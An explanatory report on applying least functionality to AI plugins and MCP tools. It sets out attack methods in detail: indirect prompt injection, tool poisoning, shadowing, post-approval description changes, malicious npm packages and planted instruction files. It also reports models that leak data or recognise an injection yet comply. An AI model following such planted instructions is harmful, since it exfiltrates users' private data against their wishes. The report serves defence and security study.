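# Securing plugins and APIs for AI systems under the principle of least functionality

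## How AI models use plugins and APIs, and what least functionality means

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a calendar, look up a flight or change a row in a database without a tool, which is a single function, such as "search flights" or "read message", that another program runs at the model's request. A plugin is an installable package or connected service that supplies one or more tools. Vendors also call plugins extensions, connectors or skills. Most plugins work by calling an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing a tool call, reading the result and choosing again until it finishes the task.

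*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. Each tool gives a mistaken model another way to do damage and an attacker another way in. Under the principle of least functionality, a long-standing idea in computer security, a system should offer only the functions its purpose requires, and its owner should remove or block the rest. Engineers wrote the principle for servers and network ports, and it is harder to apply to software that picks its own actions from text, as a single tool call shows.

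### One tool call, step by step

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, uses a travel assistant as its example. A user asks for a trip abroad in a few words, and the assistant works out the nearest international airport, looks up visa rules, finds flights and compiles an itinerary. It does this through MCP, an open protocol Anthropic released in November 2024, which is now the usual way to connect AI applications to tools.

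Four parts take part in each call. The host is the application that runs the model, holds the connections to plugins and carries out or refuses tool calls. Inside the host sits an MCP client, the component that turns requests into protocol messages; as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) explains, one host can run several clients. The MCP server is the program that offers the tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or on a vendor's. Behind it stands the downstream API, here an airline's booking system. A search for flights then goes like this:

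1. The client fetches the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the parameters. The host places these entries in the model's context (the text that the model reads before it produces anything), together with the user's request.
2. The model produces a structured request instead of an answer: the name of the flight-search tool, with an origin, a destination and a date as its arguments. Nothing outside the model has happened yet.
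3. The host checks the request, or doesn't, and the client sends it to the server.
4. The server runs its own code and calls the airline's API, usually with a key or token that proves its right to do so.
5. The API returns data, the server passes it back, and the host adds it to the model's context as text. The model reads it and either answers the user or requests another call.

At several points in this loop, one party relies on something that another party wrote.

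| Crossing | What passes | What the receiving side takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Server to model | Tool names and descriptions | The description matches what the code does and carries no other message |
| Model to host | A tool request with arguments | The request serves what the user wanted |
| Server to downstream API | A call with a credential | The holder of the credential has a proper reason for this call |
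| API to model | The result, as text | The text is information, whoever wrote it |

The downstream API is poorly placed to judge a request. It can verify the credential, but it usually has no record of what the user asked for or what the model had just read. As Surapani and colleagues point out, it is also both something to protect and a source of text from strangers, as with an inbox. The NSA paper quotes MCP's own documentation, "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and adds that a server users have already connected can often change its capabilities without fresh approval. The people who build the host, the server and the API therefore have to set any limits themselves.

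### Why a model is not an ordinary caller

In an ordinary program, a developer decides beforehand which API calls the code can make and under what conditions, and a reviewer can read the code and list them. In an agent, the model selects each call while the task is running, based on everything in its context, including the user's words, the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. A change to one web page in that context may therefore change the next call, even if the code stays the same.

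A deeper problem is that language models receive instructions and data in the same stream. Database programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms, and they largely solved it by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. Language models have no reliable equivalent. A host can label a passage as coming from a web page, and developers can train a model to give such passages less weight, but the label is just more text, and the model has only learned a tendency to follow it.

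Prompt injection, text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions, exploits this. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads, such as an email or a search result. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, defines prompt injection more broadly as any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. It advises assuming that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and limiting what the model may do and what its outputs can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

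Injection is dangerous because of the authority behind the tools. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority, and the idea is much older than language models. Surapani and colleagues describe how this can happen with an agent. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but the read-only limit on the original task is lost in the handover. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. Every authentication check in the chain succeeded, and the service at the end could not detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

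The same review accepts that better training measurably lowers the rate at which models propose unauthorised actions, and treats it as a first filter. It objects to relying on training alone because a model complies with some probability, whereas a check outside the model can refuse a forbidden call every time and record the refusal. Harm can also occur without an attacker. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists hallucination, badly written but innocent prompts and poor model performance among the triggers of damaging actions. A deletion tool that the system doesn't need is a hazard in all of these cases, which is a large part of the reason to remove it.

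### From ChatGPT plugins to installable packages

*MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how, before AI models had tools, a model would suggest a list of steps and the user would open the calendar, find the document and send the email.

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to plugins in March 2023. A developer published a machine-readable description of a web API, and the model could call that API during a conversation. OWASP's *LLM07*, the entry on insecure plugin design in the 2023-24 risk list, describes plugins of that generation as extensions that the model called automatically, with no control by the surrounding application over their execution. Because context windows were small, plugins were likely to accept free text from the model without checking its type or content.

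Function calling, which OpenAI added to its API in June 2023, restored a check between a model's request and its execution. The developer supplies descriptions of functions, the model returns a function name and arguments as structured data, and the developer's own code controls whether the function runs. OpenAI withdrew the original ChatGPT plugins in 2024.

With function calling, developers still had to write separate connectors for each application. With MCP, a developer writes one server and any host that supports the protocol can use it. The NSA paper describes MCP as the de facto standard. But this reuse makes least functionality harder to achieve. The person who writes the server decides which tools it offers without knowing what any particular host is for, and so has good reason to offer as much of the underlying API as possible. The set of tools then has to be narrowed on the host's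 side.

In a July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the opening handshake and the session identifier, so each request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and client capabilities. A server's list of tools also no longer varies between connections, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026). If two conversations use the same login and one should have fewer tools, the host has to leave out the extra ones.

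The packages that users install can also contain more than they used to. The Model Context Protocol project adopted the MCP Bundle, a file format that lets users install a server on their machine with one click. By 2026, a vendor's plugin package may combine MCP servers with skills. Skills are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the host loads when a task seems to need them. One installation can therefore add code, tools and instructions for the model, even if the user wanted only one function.

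### Least functionality in NIST's catalogue

The standard definition of least functionality comes from SP 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under control CM-7, an organisation configures a system to provide only the capabilities essential to its mission, and prohibits or restricts particular functions, ports, protocols, software and services. NIST leaves the organisation to specify both the essential capabilities and the restrictions, so it must write down what the system is for before it can apply the control. Optional enhancements add a periodic review, removal of anything the review finds unnecessary, and a policy of running only software on an approved list.

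For companies that handle sensitive but unclassified US government information, Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations*, set out a stricter wording. Requirement 03.04.06 of that document (SP 800-171r3) has four steps:

- Configure the system to provide only mission-essential capabilities.
- Prohibit or restrict listed functions, ports, protocols, connections and services.
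- Review the system at set intervals for unnecessary or insecure ones.
- Disable or remove those.

Review and removal are therefore required here, whereas in CM-7 they are an enhancement. The word "connections" is also new and fits plugins well.

NIST's reasoning applies to AI plugins with little change. Systems often arrive with functions switched on that the organisation doesn't need. Running several services from one component is convenient, but each extra service adds risk, so NIST recommends limiting a component to one function where feasible. A plugin with a dozen tools for a task that needs only one also carries unneeded functions. So does a plugin that developers tried, replaced with a better one and never disconnected, a case that OWASP records and that only a periodic review would catch.

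The phrase "mission-essential" suits a general assistant poorly, because the assistant's mission can change with every message, while a payroll server's stays the same for years. An organisation that fills in NIST's blank with "whatever staff may need" formally meets the control without removing any functions. The principle restricts agents only if someone defines their purpose more narrowly, for each deployment or even each task. NIST has not yet said how to do this. Under its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project, it plans versions of the catalogue for single agents and groups of agents, but by October 2026 it had released an outline only for predictive AI.

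One catalogue, the Secure Controls Framework, does address agents by name. Its *AI Agent Limitations* control defines least functionality as restricting an agent to communicate with the fewest applications, services and networks that its tasks require. This is narrower than NIST's idea because it limits what an agent may connect to, but not what it may do once connected. An agent with one necessary connection would meet the control even if the connected service offered forty tools and the task required only two.

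### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

Writers on agents often conflate least functionality with the related principle of least privilege, which means giving each user, program or tool only the access rights its task needs. Ross and Pillitteri list the two separately, with least privilege under access control and least functionality under configuration management. If an administrator removes a delete function, nobody can call it through that system. If the administrator instead withholds the right to delete, the function is still there, the model can still request it, and safety depends on the service refusing the request.

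OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for the weakness that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output cause damaging actions. It attributes this weakness to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy, and often to more than one of them. Its examples show that any one of the three can be excessive while the other two are appropriate.

An agent that only needs to read documents in a repository has excess functionality if the developer gives it a third-party plugin that can also modify and delete them. The plugin's account may well be read-only, in which case deletion requests will fail. But the model can still call the delete tool, and those requests could succeed if someone later expands the account's permissions.

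A plugin can have excessive permissions that its tool list doesn't reveal. For example, a plugin's only tool might read from a database, while the plugin logs in with an identity that can also insert, update and delete records. A flaw in the plugin's code could then let a query change the data.

Autonomy concerns whether the assistant can act without the user's approval. For example, a user may want an assistant that can delete the user's own documents. If the plugin offers that function and its account can reach only those documents, its functionality and permissions match its purpose. But if the plugin doesn't ask the user to confirm before deleting, the assistant could still misread a sentence and delete a year of work.

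The remedies therefore don't substitute for one another, though any one of them may be enough to stop a given attack, as in OWASP's example of a mail summariser that can also send mail. Removing a function requires no judgement when a call is made. Restricting permissions works if the downstream service enforces them correctly. Human approval works if the person reads the request before approving it, which makes it the least reliable of these protections and the wrong one to use in place of the others.

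OWASP's rankings show how attention has moved from the plugin to the system around it. The 2023-24 list ranked insecure plugin design seventh and excessive agency eighth. The plugin entry was written for plugin developers and mostly covered input handling, with examples such as single free-text fields, raw database commands in place of parameters, and missing authorisation. It included only half a sentence of advice on exposing as little functionality as possible. The 2025 list had no separate plugin entry and ranked excessive agency sixth. Under excessive agency, its first recommendations were to limit the number of plugins and the functions inside them.

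OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. Excessive agency now ranks third, after prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure and immediately before supply chain risks, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the three causes are unchanged, as is the core advice to use fewer tools, with fewer functions in each and fewer permissions.

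It is unclear how reliable the ranking is, because it combines practitioners' opinions with recorded incidents, and the two disagree sharply on prompt injection. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the same argument could be used to explain away almost any gap between opinion and record. By contrast, in the OWASP (2026) announcement of the list, Michael Bargury of Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident data agree most clearly, though he has a commercial interest in the point because Zenity sells security for agents.

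### Five levels at which to limit a system

Removing a plugin is the bluntest way to limit an agent, and an agent with too few tools is of little use. Surapani and colleagues name five levels at which a designer can restrict a tool-using system. The examples in the right-hand column apply these levels to the travel assistant. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts for part of a task.

| Level | What the limit governs | In a travel assistant |
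|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the model has in its context at all | Flight search and visa lookup are there; payment is not |
| Invocation | Whether the current step requires the chosen tool | The host refuses a calendar lookup when the user has asked only about visa rules |
| Arguments | The object, recipient, query, path, amount or content of the call | Flight search accepts airport codes and dates, and no free text |
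| Returned data | How much of the result reaches the model | The host strips passport numbers from a traveller's profile |
| Delegation | What authority a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that compares hotel prices gets no access to email |

The review classifies all five under least privilege. In this report's terms, choosing which tools are visible is least functionality in NIST's sense, applied to individual functions. Tightly defining a tool's arguments can similarly restrict what that tool can do. The limits on returned data and delegation are closer to least privilege.

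Stopping at the top row is a common mistake, because a short tool list can still leave every remaining tool with broad powers. This pattern is called inventory-only restriction. In the extreme case, a single tool that runs any command on a computer provides nearly every function the machine has, so the number of tools is a poor measure of functionality. OWASP recommends replacing such open-ended tools with specific ones where possible, for instance a file-writing function instead of a general command line.

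Even with all five levels in place, a check that looks at one call at a time can miss harm that comes from a sequence of calls. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an email, but doing one after the other can leak the file's contents. Security tests can also easily overlook the drawbacks of tight limits. These limits can restrict the improvisation that makes agents valuable, and users are more likely to switch them off if the system refuses legitimate calls or asks for permission every few seconds. Surapani and colleagues want designers to measure false denials, delay and the burden on users alongside the share of attacks prevented, and they report that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so.

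## How attackers reach a system through its tools

To trigger a harmful sequence of tool calls, an attacker has to get text into the model's context or code into one of its plugins. In the first case, the plugins are all legitimate, but one of them fetches an email, web page or code issue that the attacker wrote. In the second, a plugin is malicious from the start or becomes malicious after people have come to rely on it. A defender has to both vet plugins and distrust the content they fetch, because each measure addresses only one of these cases.

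### Hostile text through an honest tool

The attacker writes text where the victim's tools will read it, such as in a forum post, a shared document or an email. Later, a user makes a normal request, perhaps for a summary of recent posts on a subject, and the host calls a reading tool. The result enters the model's context with the attacker's text in it. If the model follows that text, it next requests a tool the user never meant to use, one that opens a local file or searches old messages. A third call puts the contents into an email, a web request or a public post, and the user still gets the summary.

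*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *Mind Your Server*) calls these stages ingestion, collection and disclosure. In its account, the attacker needs only a place to write instructions the model will read and an address to receive the data. The attacker has no access to the host, the model or any server, and doesn't know what files the victim has or which plugins are connected. The instruction can be loosely worded because the model has the tool list in its context and can match the instruction to whatever tools are available.

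The delay between an attack and its effect can be long if the agent keeps notes between sessions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a document retrieved during a routine search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and alter its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. None of the benchmarks in that survey of 116 papers covers attacks that span sessions, so there is little basis for comparing their success with that of faster attacks.

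### The lethal trifecta

The software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" also named the combination that makes this kind of theft possible. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an agent is open to data theft when it has three things at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker may have written
- some way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

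This kind of theft requires an agent that can access private data, reads content an attacker controls, and can send data out. An agent with no private data has nothing worth leaking, however many hostile pages it reads. If the agent has private data but can't send it out, the model may still follow the attacker's instruction, but the data won't reach the attacker.

A review that approves plugins one at a time can therefore miss a dangerous combination. A mail reader, a file reader and a plugin that posts to a website may each be safe alone, but together they can let an attacker steal data. Willison objects that MCP invites this risk by encouraging users to mix tools from different sources. When researchers find such a hole in a vendor's own product, the vendor usually fixes it by blocking the route by which data leaves, but no vendor can do that for a combination that a user has put together.

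The way out is the hardest of the three to spot. A tool that loads an image or shows a link for the user to click can carry data out in the address. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes this problem in a Slack plugin that Anthropic published and no longer maintains. Even when the plugin posted to a private channel inside one company, data could leave through a link in the message. Slack fetches linked pages to show previews, so posting the link caused a request to an outside server, which included any data the model had written into the link. This risk was hard to see from the plugin's tool list, which showed a tool for posting messages to colleagues.

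The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that lacks part of it can still do serious harm, such as deleting records or paying a false invoice, if it reads untrusted text and has a tool that can take those actions.

### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack in which a single plugin, GitHub's official MCP server, supplied all three parts. GitHub hosts developers' code in public or private repositories, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one.

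Researchers at Invariant, a security company, set up an account with one public repository and several private ones. They filed an issue containing an injection on the public repository. The account's owner then asked the assistant, Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The model read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America.

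This was a demonstration on the company's own account, and Invariant sells products that protect against such attacks. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, so the attack works only if the user has chosen "always allow" or approves calls without reading them. Invariant reports that many users have chosen "always allow".

The server's code had no bug. It read issues and repositories and opened pull requests as intended, and Invariant concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server. In its guidance paper, the NSA points out that the user grants the server blanket access to every repository, and says this let "malicious or compromised tools" publish private content, but the tools in Invariant's demonstration were neither. Both accounts agree that a question about one repository ran with access to all of them, which is something a defender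 can change. Invariant proposed limiting each session to one repository, which would have stopped this attack even though the model followed the injected instructions.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks leaks of data with a recognisable format. A salary or a plan to move abroad has no such format, so the leak in the demonstration would probably have passed the scan.

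### How common the ingredients are

Zhao and colleagues counted how many public plugins could play a part in such a chain. They collected 1,360 MCP servers, containing 12,230 tools, from two directories and an open-source list. A language model used the tools' descriptions to sort them into those that bring in outside text, those that read private data and those that send data out, and three reviewers checked the results. This gave 5,666 candidates. The researchers then ran them in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and kept those that worked as described. That left 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) on 370 servers (27.2%).

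Tools are on this list because of what they normally do, such as sending mail, and not because they are faulty. The breakdown also supports Willison's point about combinations. 487 tools bring in outside text, 406 read private data and 190 send data out, but only two do all three. In nearly every case the user creates the danger by connecting several plugins, each reasonable alone. The true share is probably higher than 8.7%, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't readily open, and others failed to run.

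The same team then built ten chains of three tools each, favouring popular servers, and ran each chain ten times with human approval switched off. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs succeeded, and no chain worked every time. The chain that always failed joined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a music-collection tool. The researchers think it is harder to lead a model from one tool to the next when the tools have little to do with each other. One successful chain used only a Microsoft 365 server, which could read a new email, list old ones and send them on.

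The researchers also ran one chain (fetch a page, read a file, send an email) on five hosts with seven models and three differently worded injections. The model mattered far more than the host. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in at least two of five attempts in every combination tested. These are all 2025 models, and the researchers wrote the injections in advance, so a score of zero means only that those three wordings failed.

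### When the plugin is the attacker

A plugin can be malicious from its first release, become malicious later, or impersonate a legitimate plugin. Only some of these methods require the attacker to mislead the model.

| Method | What the attacker does | Must the model be misled? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Puts instructions in a tool's name, description or parameter definitions | Yes |
| Steering an honest tool | Writes a description that changes how the model uses another plugin | Yes |
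| Look-alike name | Publishes under a name that people or software confuse with a trusted one | No |
| Change after approval | Releases a harmless version, then alters its description or code | Only if the change is in the description |
| Compromised maintainer or dependency | Takes over the account, or a component, behind an honest plugin | Usually not |

Before MCP existed, *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) studied the original ChatGPT plugins and treated a plugin as a possible attacker against users, the platform and other plugins.

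Invariant Labs named tool poisoning in its *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025). The company built a plugin that added two numbers, but whose description told the model to first read a configuration file and a private login key and pass them along in a spare parameter. In Cursor, the model did so. The user saw a request to add two numbers and a confirmation box that hid the stolen key.

Tool descriptions are a good place to hide malicious instructions because the host loads all of them before the model chooses a tool. Even a plugin that nobody uses can therefore influence the model, which is a strong practical reason to remove it. The hidden instruction can also take effect only after a delay. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) gives the example of a description that tells the model to wait for a common phrase such as "thank you" and then send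 the whole conversation to the attacker. A short test of the plugin could easily miss this.

A malicious plugin can misuse another plugin's tools in the same way. Invariant connected a trusted mail plugin to Cursor alongside its own malicious plugin for adding numbers, whose description now contained a false rule about how to use the mail tool. The model sent every email to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient. Invariant calls this shadowing. It works even if no one uses the adding tool, so the session log can contain only calls to trusted tools.

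### The WhatsApp demonstration

Six days later, Invariant Labs combined shadowing with changing a plugin after approval. Its *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has connected a legitimate WhatsApp plugin and then adds a second plugin that offers a random fact of the day.

1. The user reads the second plugin's description, which is harmless, and approves it.
2. The next time the plugin starts, its server supplies a different description, which contains false rules for sending WhatsApp messages. The host doesn't tell the user about the change.
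3. The user asks the assistant to send somebody a message. The model addresses it to the attacker's number and attaches the user's chat history.
4. The host asks for confirmation. The box shows a bare phone number and what looks like a short greeting, and the rest of the message sits off to the right, where the user would have to scroll to find it.

WhatsApp's encryption didn't stop the attack, because WhatsApp itself delivered the messages to the attacker. Sandboxing the hostile server wouldn't have helped either, since the attack used the server's text rather than its code. The human check failed because the designers of the confirmation box hadn't planned for someone trying to hide a message.

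Two days later, Invariant added a version of the attack that needed no hostile plugin. The attacker sent the victim a WhatsApp message, and the assistant read it while listing chats and leaked the user's contacts. The text from the first experiment failed until the researchers adapted it to its new context. They suspect that training leads models to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions. If they are right, malicious instructions are more likely to work in a plugin's description than in an email, although an email is far easier to get in front of a victim.

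### Tools that volunteer

An attacker can also get an agent to call a hostile tool by describing it as a useful step before or after a popular one. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a video search tool that expects its input in an unusual format. The attacker supplies a second tool that is supposed to prepare that input, so the agent calls it whenever it needs a video. The second tool can then copy the user's query or quietly replace it.

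To measure how many tools are vulnerable to such companions, the researchers wrote a scanner that creates a companion for each target tool and runs an agent on tasks that suit the target. They tested 66 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two widely used kits for building agents. For at least 75% of the targets, a companion could insert itself into the agent's work. Among those, the companion could harvest data in 72% of cases and falsify information in 68%, so each attack worked on roughly half of the 66 tools. The study used models of the GPT-4o generation, and rates against current models may well differ.

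The targets weren't at fault, except perhaps for having awkward input formats. Limiting a tool to the data its job requires also does little to help, because the attacker decides what the tool claims to do and can, for example, present it as an address checker to give it a plausible reason to see addresses.

### Malicious packages in real use

Invariant and the academic teams attacked their own test systems. The first hostile MCP server that researchers reported in real use, in September 2025, worked without misleading any model. Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. Somebody copied the code of its official MCP server from GitHub and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, where the name was free because Postmark had not published its server there. Fifteen versions worked properly. The next one, 1.0.16, added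 one line that blind-copied every email to an outside address, according to the security company Koi, which discovered it. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, records the same version and method.

It is unclear how many people the package affected. Koi gave a figure of 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were affected. That estimate, which Koi itself calls a guess, looks high. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports a little over 1,643 downloads in total and dates the malicious version to 17 September, nine days before the database entry. A package with that total can't have had 1,500 downloads a week for long, and some downloads of any package come from automated systems.

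The model requested an email, and the plugin sent it and reported success. The extra recipient appeared in neither the request nor the result, so neither the model nor a host that inspected every argument could have detected it. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation, but copies already on users' machines kept working.

A package from a genuine publisher can also be malicious. In November 2025, a self-spreading program known as Sha1-Hulud infected "@postman/postman-mcp-server", a package from Postman, which makes software for building APIs and is unrelated to Postmark. Checking the publisher's name before installing the package would not have revealed the infection. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) records that the malicious code steals tokens.

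Attackers can also exploit a tool's name after installation. Some hosts look up tools by name in both local modules and public registries, and the NSA reports that attackers have used name collisions to get their own code loaded. Attackers can also use the skills bundled into many plugin packages. A malicious skill is harder to spot than a poisoned tool description, because skills normally consist of instructions, while a description has no reason to include instructions about other tools.

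### Planted files and the Binance theft

The user may not have to install the attacker's plugin. Coding agents read instruction files in a project's folder that explain how to work on its code. In October 2026 researchers found that a planted instruction file could make coding agents register an attacker's MCP server. The first path then leads to the second, because a stranger's text, which would normally influence one session, adds a plugin whose descriptions the host may load in later sessions. Any limit on tools gives little protection if the agent can remove it by editing its own configuration.

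In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft known to have involved an AI tool. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that this tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The attack is harder to classify because "hijacking" might mean injected text, a stolen login or a flaw in the tool's code, and each calls for a different defence. The case is good evidence that capable attackers now target in-house AI tools, but it reveals little about how they get into them.

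### Success rates against 2026 models

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports a large test of tool poisoning run in July 2026. The researchers connected each agent to an honest server, with file and web tools, and to a hostile server with poisoned text. They put a marked secret in a workspace file, used a logging server to stand in for the attacker's, and gave each agent an ordinary task. The test covered all 9,720 combinations of 45 attack scenarios, 18 models and 12 set-ups. The set-ups were OpenAI's plain API and 11 agent frameworks, which are code libraries that developers use to build hosts.

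The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, was 22.9% among the combinations that gave a verdict. The researchers count several outcomes as success. In 64.9% of the successful attacks, the evidence is a tool call that targeted the attacker's address or the planted file. Another 23.0% reached the logging server without the secret, and 12.1% delivered the secret (255 cases, under 3% of all verdicts). A real attacker would probably do better than 3%, because in about half of the successes the model called a tool on the hostile server. The test server only recorded these calls, but a real one could have kept or forwarded their contents.

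Results varied enormously between models. The table gives nine of the 18.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, used 1,348 malicious cases on 45 real servers and found that more capable models were often easier to exploit. One explanation is that they follow instructions better, whoever wrote them. Mistral's models still fit this pattern, since the rate doubled from Large 2 to Large 3, but Anthropic's three newest models have rates several times lower than Sonnet 4.5's. Shaikh and Montaruli infer that a company's investment in safety training predicts resistance better than a model's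 size or age, though they can't rule out other differences between the models.

The rankings also change with the attack. DeepSeek R1 leaked constantly in the web-page test by Zhao and colleagues but hardly ever in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from no failures to 14.5%. Part of the reason may be that some models seldom manage to call tools in a given set-up, which makes them look safe in a test like Shaikh and Montaruli's. The two researchers didn't measure how well the models completed the same tasks without poisoning. A buyer who relies on a single table of results may be choosing a model that resists only one family of attacks.

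Even the lowest rates may understate the risk. The scenarios come from published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar attacks. Every model also faced the same scenarios, and an attacker who adjusts the wording to a particular model could succeed more often. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same verdict, which suggests that an attacker who finds wording that works on a given system can expect it to work again. A model may also flag an attack and still comply with it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

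Ordinary poisoned tool descriptions, written in plain language, succeeded 27.2% of the time, while instructions hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 attempts. Scenarios that put the instruction in Chinese or German and presented it as a compliance requirement succeeded 66.0% of the time. A reviewer who screens descriptions for suspicious English will therefore miss some of the most effective attacks.

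The frameworks offered almost no deliberate protection. None of them inspects the text of tool descriptions, and attack success rates in nine of the 12 set-ups were between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed because of design features unrelated to any deliberate defence. Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios before the model saw anything and lowered its rate to 16.6%. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completes the outgoing call that an attack needs. The rate for smolagents was higher, at 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as program code, and the researchers think safety training carries over less well to that format.

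Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that the host's review of tool calls protects against later changes. LangChain holds that its library should pass on server information unaltered. Microsoft answered that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Each reply makes sense for its own component, but together they leave protection to whoever decides to connect the plugin.

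### The ceiling on an attack

An attacker on either path can do only what the system itself can do. Injected text can make a model request a payment, but the request has no effect if no connected tool can make payments. The system's capabilities therefore limit the damage, regardless of how clever the injection is or how well the model resists it, and the system's owner can lower that limit in advance.

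The tool list alone is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. A plugin that runs on a user's machine without a sandbox can generally do anything the user's account can do, regardless of which tools it lists. The infected Postman package could take tokens even though none of its listed tools had that function, and a stolen token may keep working long after the user has removed the plugin. An attack is therefore limited by what the connected code can do and what its credentials allow, but only while the agent can't connect anything more.

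Small changes in an agent's access make a large difference to the harm an attack can do. If the agent in the GitHub case had been able to reach only the public repository, it would still have followed the instructions planted in the issue, but it would have had no private data to publish.

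## Limiting which tools a model can call

Removing a tool limits what any attack can do, but it is hard for the owner to choose which tools to remove, because an agent's purpose is often vague and some tasks need the same tool that an attacker wants.

### Working from the task to the tools

A designer who starts from a plugin's catalogue tends to keep whatever looks useful. Starting from the task gives a shorter list:

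1. Write down the steps of the task.
2. For each step, name the narrowest function that performs it.
3. Disconnect every plugin that supplies none of those functions.
4. In the plugins that remain, switch off every other tool, or find a plugin that lacks them.
5. Replace open-ended tools, such as a command line, with specific ones.

Identifying the narrowest function a step needs takes the most thought. A step described as "look in the database" may need only a tool that returns the price of one product, rather than a general query tool. The tool's code also has to enforce that limit. OWASP describes a plugin that is meant to run one specific shell command but fails to block others.

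If a host disables a tool only by leaving it out of the model's context, the model may still try to call it, perhaps because an attacker's text mentioned its name, and a host that doesn't check the call will carry it out. The host therefore has to refuse calls to any tool it didn't show the model. Removing the function from the plugin is safer still, because nobody can then switch it back on by accident.

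The designer also needs a complete list of the agent's tools before deciding which to remove. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads an agent's code for possible tools, prompts the agent to use each one in a controlled environment, and checks the record of which tools ran. On 500 test agents assembled from a pool of 20 tools, it missed 0.3% of the tools and listed none that did not exist. The software also rewrites each tool's description based on the tool's observed behaviour. In tests on one agent framework, this reduced the success rate of attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions to zero.

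Excess tools can be a problem even without an attack. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent in regulated finance that checked customers' identities, using tools for credit records, documents, policies and bank payments. Reviewers found no abuse, but the agent could do more than any single case required, and nobody could justify the extra access in the access review.

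Limiting tools has a drawback, though. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers who build agents, found that reducing risk often meant limiting the autonomy, adaptability and tool use that made the product an agent.

### A mail assistant with twelve tools

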